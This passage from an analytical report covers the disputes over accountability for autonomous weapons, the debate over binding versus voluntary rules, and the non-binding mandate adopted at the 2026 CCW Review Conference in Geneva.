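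The United States also wanted to replace "must" with "need to", because it did not think the paragraph reflected a current legal obligation. Russia preferred "are encouraged to". Ukraine had argued the day before that effective investigation is a duty under customary law, and Panama wanted to keep "must" to guarantee accountability. The American objection is in tension with the view that existing law is enough. If states have no clear duty to maintain a system for dealing with these incidents, the liability rules may never be applied.

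The dispute over traceability raises the same problem. Pakistan said it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, while the United States and Israel wanted to delete the sub-paragraph that contained the term. Chile, Peru and others regretted that "explainable" had already been removed from that sub-paragraph. Britain noted that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing a system's output, not to tracing a weapon to an accountable decision-maker.

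As a simpler solution, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states keep enough records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon functioned. In the bus case, the most important log might not survive, because the munition recorded its last two minutes after losing the link and then exploded. The army would also need to keep the reconnaissance footage and a copy of the exact software so that engineers could try to reproduce the error.

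These clauses would make it easier to identify people who acted wrongly, but they leave an accountability gap when nobody did. That gap is reasonable in criminal law, since lowering the mental element just to obtain a conviction would create the scapegoats that Elish feared. It is harder to defend for compensation, which the December clauses on responsibility do not mention, although IHLYI urged states to make it easier for victims to claim reparations in civil courts. A state that accepts a known error rate for a military advantage could also accept a duty to compensate the people those errors harm.

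France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects that experts still had to discuss, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting. In the case of the bus, the experts would have to decide who keeps the evidence, who investigates the officials as well as the operator, and who pays the families if everyone followed the rules.

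## Whether new binding law is needed, and what the conference decided

The main dispute in November was over whether new rules should be legally binding, because a rule about who keeps the evidence or pays the families does little good if governments are free to ignore it. Some governments wanted to negotiate a protocol that would bind the states that joined it, while others wanted a voluntary text or no new text.

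### The case for relying on existing law

Almost everyone in Geneva accepts that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Opponents of a treaty argue that if a commander breaks that law with an autonomous munition, governments should enforce the existing rules. Oleg Postnikov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, said in October that international law already contains a wide range of restrictions and that Russia sees no sufficient grounds for more, according to Monavista Daily's *Россия выступила против немедленного запрета автономного оружия* (2026).

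The United States adds that a treaty would be slow and rigid. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes the US working paper of 4 November. In it, Washington argued that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratifications and revise it more easily as technology and military practice change. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

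The CCW's history partly supports the complaint about speed. States took 16 years to tighten its protocol on mines, and the blinding-laser protocol of October 1995 entered into force in July 1998. A protocol that set accuracy standards for today's image classifiers would probably be out of date before it took effect. But most of the limits under discussion concern how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which kinds of target, which would make as much sense for a weapon built in 2040.

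Another objection is that a treaty restrains only the states that join it, which tend to be the careful ones. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun thinks this makes sense because Japan could otherwise accept limits that China, Russia and North Korea do not. The landmine ban shows that the problem is real, since several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint noted in March.

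This is the most serious objection, but it also applies to a voluntary text, which a government can ignore even more easily than it can stay out of a protocol. The two differ in how firmly they bind careful states, which can drop a voluntary limit in a crisis without formally leaving a treaty. That reassures their generals but not the civilians the limit is supposed to protect.

The first two objections are also hard to reconcile. If existing law already requires everything that a protocol would require, the protocol cannot deprive armies of useful weapons they may lawfully use today. Opponents can answer that negotiators might accidentally make the law stricter while trying to restate it. Careful drafting can reduce that risk.

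### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but say it doesn't settle how much control a person must have. The *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, issued with the ICRC's president in 2023, argues that without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". JURIST reports that most governments at the conference thought the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

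The expert group's last session is good evidence for this, since delegations that accepted the same basic rules disagreed about when a person must judge an attack and whether the control measures are compulsory. If one army's lawyers allow a tank-hunting munition an hour over a town and another's allow ten minutes, no article gives the answer, and both sides can only argue from general words such as "feasible".

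But this is an argument for clearer rules, and clear rules need not be binding. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, agreed in 2008 on the Montreux Document, which restates the law on private military companies and lists good practices without creating new obligations. A similar document could explain what control over an autonomous weapon involves, while a binding text could be as vague as the law it is meant to clarify, especially if 128 governments have to agree on every sentence.

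Whether a text is binding matters most for rules that go beyond existing law, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An army that considers such a weapon lawful and useful is unlikely to give it up because of a voluntary text, particularly if its rivals keep theirs. Governments that want this ban therefore need a binding protocol, though a non-binding text can be enough for those that only want existing law explained.

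### What governments wanted

The United States proposed a five-year process in which the expert group would produce the first version of a non-binding instrument by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Until then, each country's own rules would determine how much human judgement a weapon needs, as the Pentagon's directive does now. Afterwards, governments could choose whether to follow the instrument's guidance.

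Russia objects to developing restrictions or bans, as well as to a treaty. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called developing them "premature," according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia would also let each state choose its own form of control, which would leave no outside standard for judging that choice.

Reports often group the United States and Russia together, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) did on the opening day. Both countries oppose a treaty, but they disagree on what should be adopted instead. Postnikov also criticised "responsible" military AI, which Western countries promote through voluntary declarations, as a set of rules that suits only those countries. He said that Washington rejects any restrictions on these weapons, which is hard to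 reconcile with an American proposal to spend five years on voluntary ones. If supporters of a treaty settled for a non-binding text, Russia might well object to that too.

RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) names Israel as the third country opposed to stricter rules. A treaty on the terms Israel sought in September would require armies to exercise some control but let them decide what kind.

**China's** position is less clear. It abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the subject in October, and in the expert group it wanted to keep the word "human" in front of "control". But in a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that kill indiscriminately, that operate without human control throughout a mission and that nobody can stop once they have started. If a weapon must have all these features to count as unacceptable, China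 could support a ban without giving up any weapon an army would want. **India** voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and has called a binding instrument premature. Without one, India's armed forces would continue to decide how much human control to keep.

Britain, France and Germany wanted to start negotiating and settle the legal form later. The European Union asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but also left the form open, according to EconoTimes. Deciding the form later could produce either a detailed standard of human control that is only a political promise or a binding standard that is much less detailed.

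**Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** wanted a protocol quickly. In a paper of 13 November, they proposed that the expert group meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft by the end of that year. They thought states should deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. **Peru** also favoured a protocol, which would make human control a legal duty that one party could accuse another of violating.

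The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper on the urgent need for a binding instrument. India is a member, so the paper is weak evidence of what each member would accept.

### What the support counts measure

Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a tally titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up just over three-quarters of its members. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. The difference matters because a government that is open to negotiations may still dislike the outcome.

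By early September, Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research arm, had counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the expert group's text, 70 of them CCW members (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Some of the 76 had never explicitly asked for a binding result. It also counts 130 states, including some outside the CCW, that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at any time since its monitoring began.

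The largest number comes from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members. On 29 October it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The vote shows how isolated the opponents of negotiations are, but it is a poor measure of support for a treaty, because a government that prefers a non-binding instrument could also vote in favour. The resolution also cannot bind the CCW.

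Support is lower among the states that participate most. Automated Decision Research identified 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March. Thirteen of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. These delegations would have to work out the wording, though they are not necessarily military powers.

The count of 70 CCW members matters because of Article 8 of the convention. Any state can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol, and if a majority of the members agree, he must convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 states and noted in August that such a conference would be open to all countries. In principle, supporters of negotiations already had enough states to start them without American or Russian consent.

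They would find it much harder to finish the protocol, because the conference would still have to adopt it by consensus. The United States or Russia could attend and object on the last day. The threat of such a conference might still be useful as pressure, but states that want to adopt a treaty by vote would have to negotiate it outside the CCW.

### Russia's objection and the closed talks

Switzerland held the presidency partly because the Non-Aligned Movement, whose turn it was, could not present a candidate, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting. Western states then nominated Julien Thöni, the Swiss disarmament ambassador.

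At the same meeting, Russia complained that observers had used earlier sessions for "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states. It argued that the rules give organisations no automatic right to speak. It accepted the existing rules for that meeting only, and raised the matter again on 16 November. *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ, says that Russia demanded a change to prevent observers such as the European Union from speaking. From Tuesday, governments therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal rounds closed to the public.

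The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also failed to agree on the preamble to its final declaration and could not formally review how the convention's existing protocols are working. The final document does not list the states that objected or their reasons. Since the decisive talks were held in private, outsiders know what the main governments wanted beforehand but not which of them made concessions on the wording.

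WOZ describes part of how the compromise began. At a reception on the Monday evening, Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, showed a Peruvian colleague a proposed sentence on his phone that would open the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went on to the American and Russian representatives.

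Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo, then helped Thöni draft the mandate, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). They finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, though some accounts give the official closing date of 20 November.

### The mandate

The adopted text is close to Wollenmann's sentence, but without the word "negotiations". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports Thöni as saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "elaborate" instead. The change is less important than it sounds, because in 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a treaty five years later. The conference made a bigger concession by not saying that the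 instrument would be binding.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the final document requires the expert group to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of the law of war that apply to autonomous weapons and explain how to implement them. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

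The result lies between the proposals that governments had made:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

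The United States got the amount of meeting time it wanted and avoided a commitment to a treaty, while supporters of a protocol secured a 2028 deadline and an explicit mention of a protocol as an option. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the annual meeting that November. It has 20 days over two years to write an instrument, compared with the 30 days over three years it had to write only the elements of one. The conference also agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

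The mandate covers human control mainly through those elements, which the conference formally endorsed. Besides the measures of control, they include a call for safeguards against automation bias. The group will therefore start from "control and human judgement" rather than the campaigners' "meaningful human control". Thöni expects it to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation. If the group takes the question about developing the law seriously, it could also consider the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The required degree of control could remain as uncertain as it is now if the group only restates existing law.

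Leaving the decision on legal form until the end kept every delegation in the talks, but it will make the drafting harder. A delegation that does not know whether a sentence will become law has to negotiate as if it will. The September dispute over "shall" and "should", which led to the loss of the text's clause on manufacture and transfer, could recur over every sentence about human control.

The group must also adopt its report, including the recommendation on form, by consensus, so it could finish in 2028 without recommending anything, as it did in 2021.

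### Why the verdicts differ

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward and said it showed that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate and that the main work lies ahead. Wollenmann had told WOZ during the week that the process is one of the last on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia work together.

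The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but took some comfort from the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations, which it called a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing".

The result also falls short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted by the end of 2026. In an August statement published by the ICRC, he and the ICRC's president called the conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations on a treaty. The expert group's chair had already said in March that states would realistically miss the deadline.

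Press reports varied just as much, even when they came from the same source. RTL Lëtzebuerg, drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that the talks had ended without an accord, while the New Indian Express ran AFP's own report under a headline saying that countries had opened a path towards a pact. Both readings are defensible, because the governments agreed to write rules for autonomous weapons but did not agree on any. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, put both readings on one page of his law blog, with a Swissinfo report of a "minimal consensus" above the ministry's press release. EconoTimes added to the confusion by reporting on Friday afternoon, hours before the delegates reached a decision, that the conference had ended with the mandate unresolved.

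The outcome was a failure compared with the mandate most governments wanted, and WOZ called it devastating. But the expert group's old mandate was about to expire, and without a new one the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons in 2027. Compared with having no such body, or with the previous mandate, the Swiss description is fair, if a little generous. The new mandate moves the work from a list of ideas to a complete text, but gives no government a reason to change its mind about making that text binding.

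On 24 November, before the expert group reconvened, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed a UN Security Council debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. In the title of her published speech, the ICRC declared that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". This demand is broader than the Geneva mandate, because "technology" could include the targeting software that the expert group's definition leaves out.
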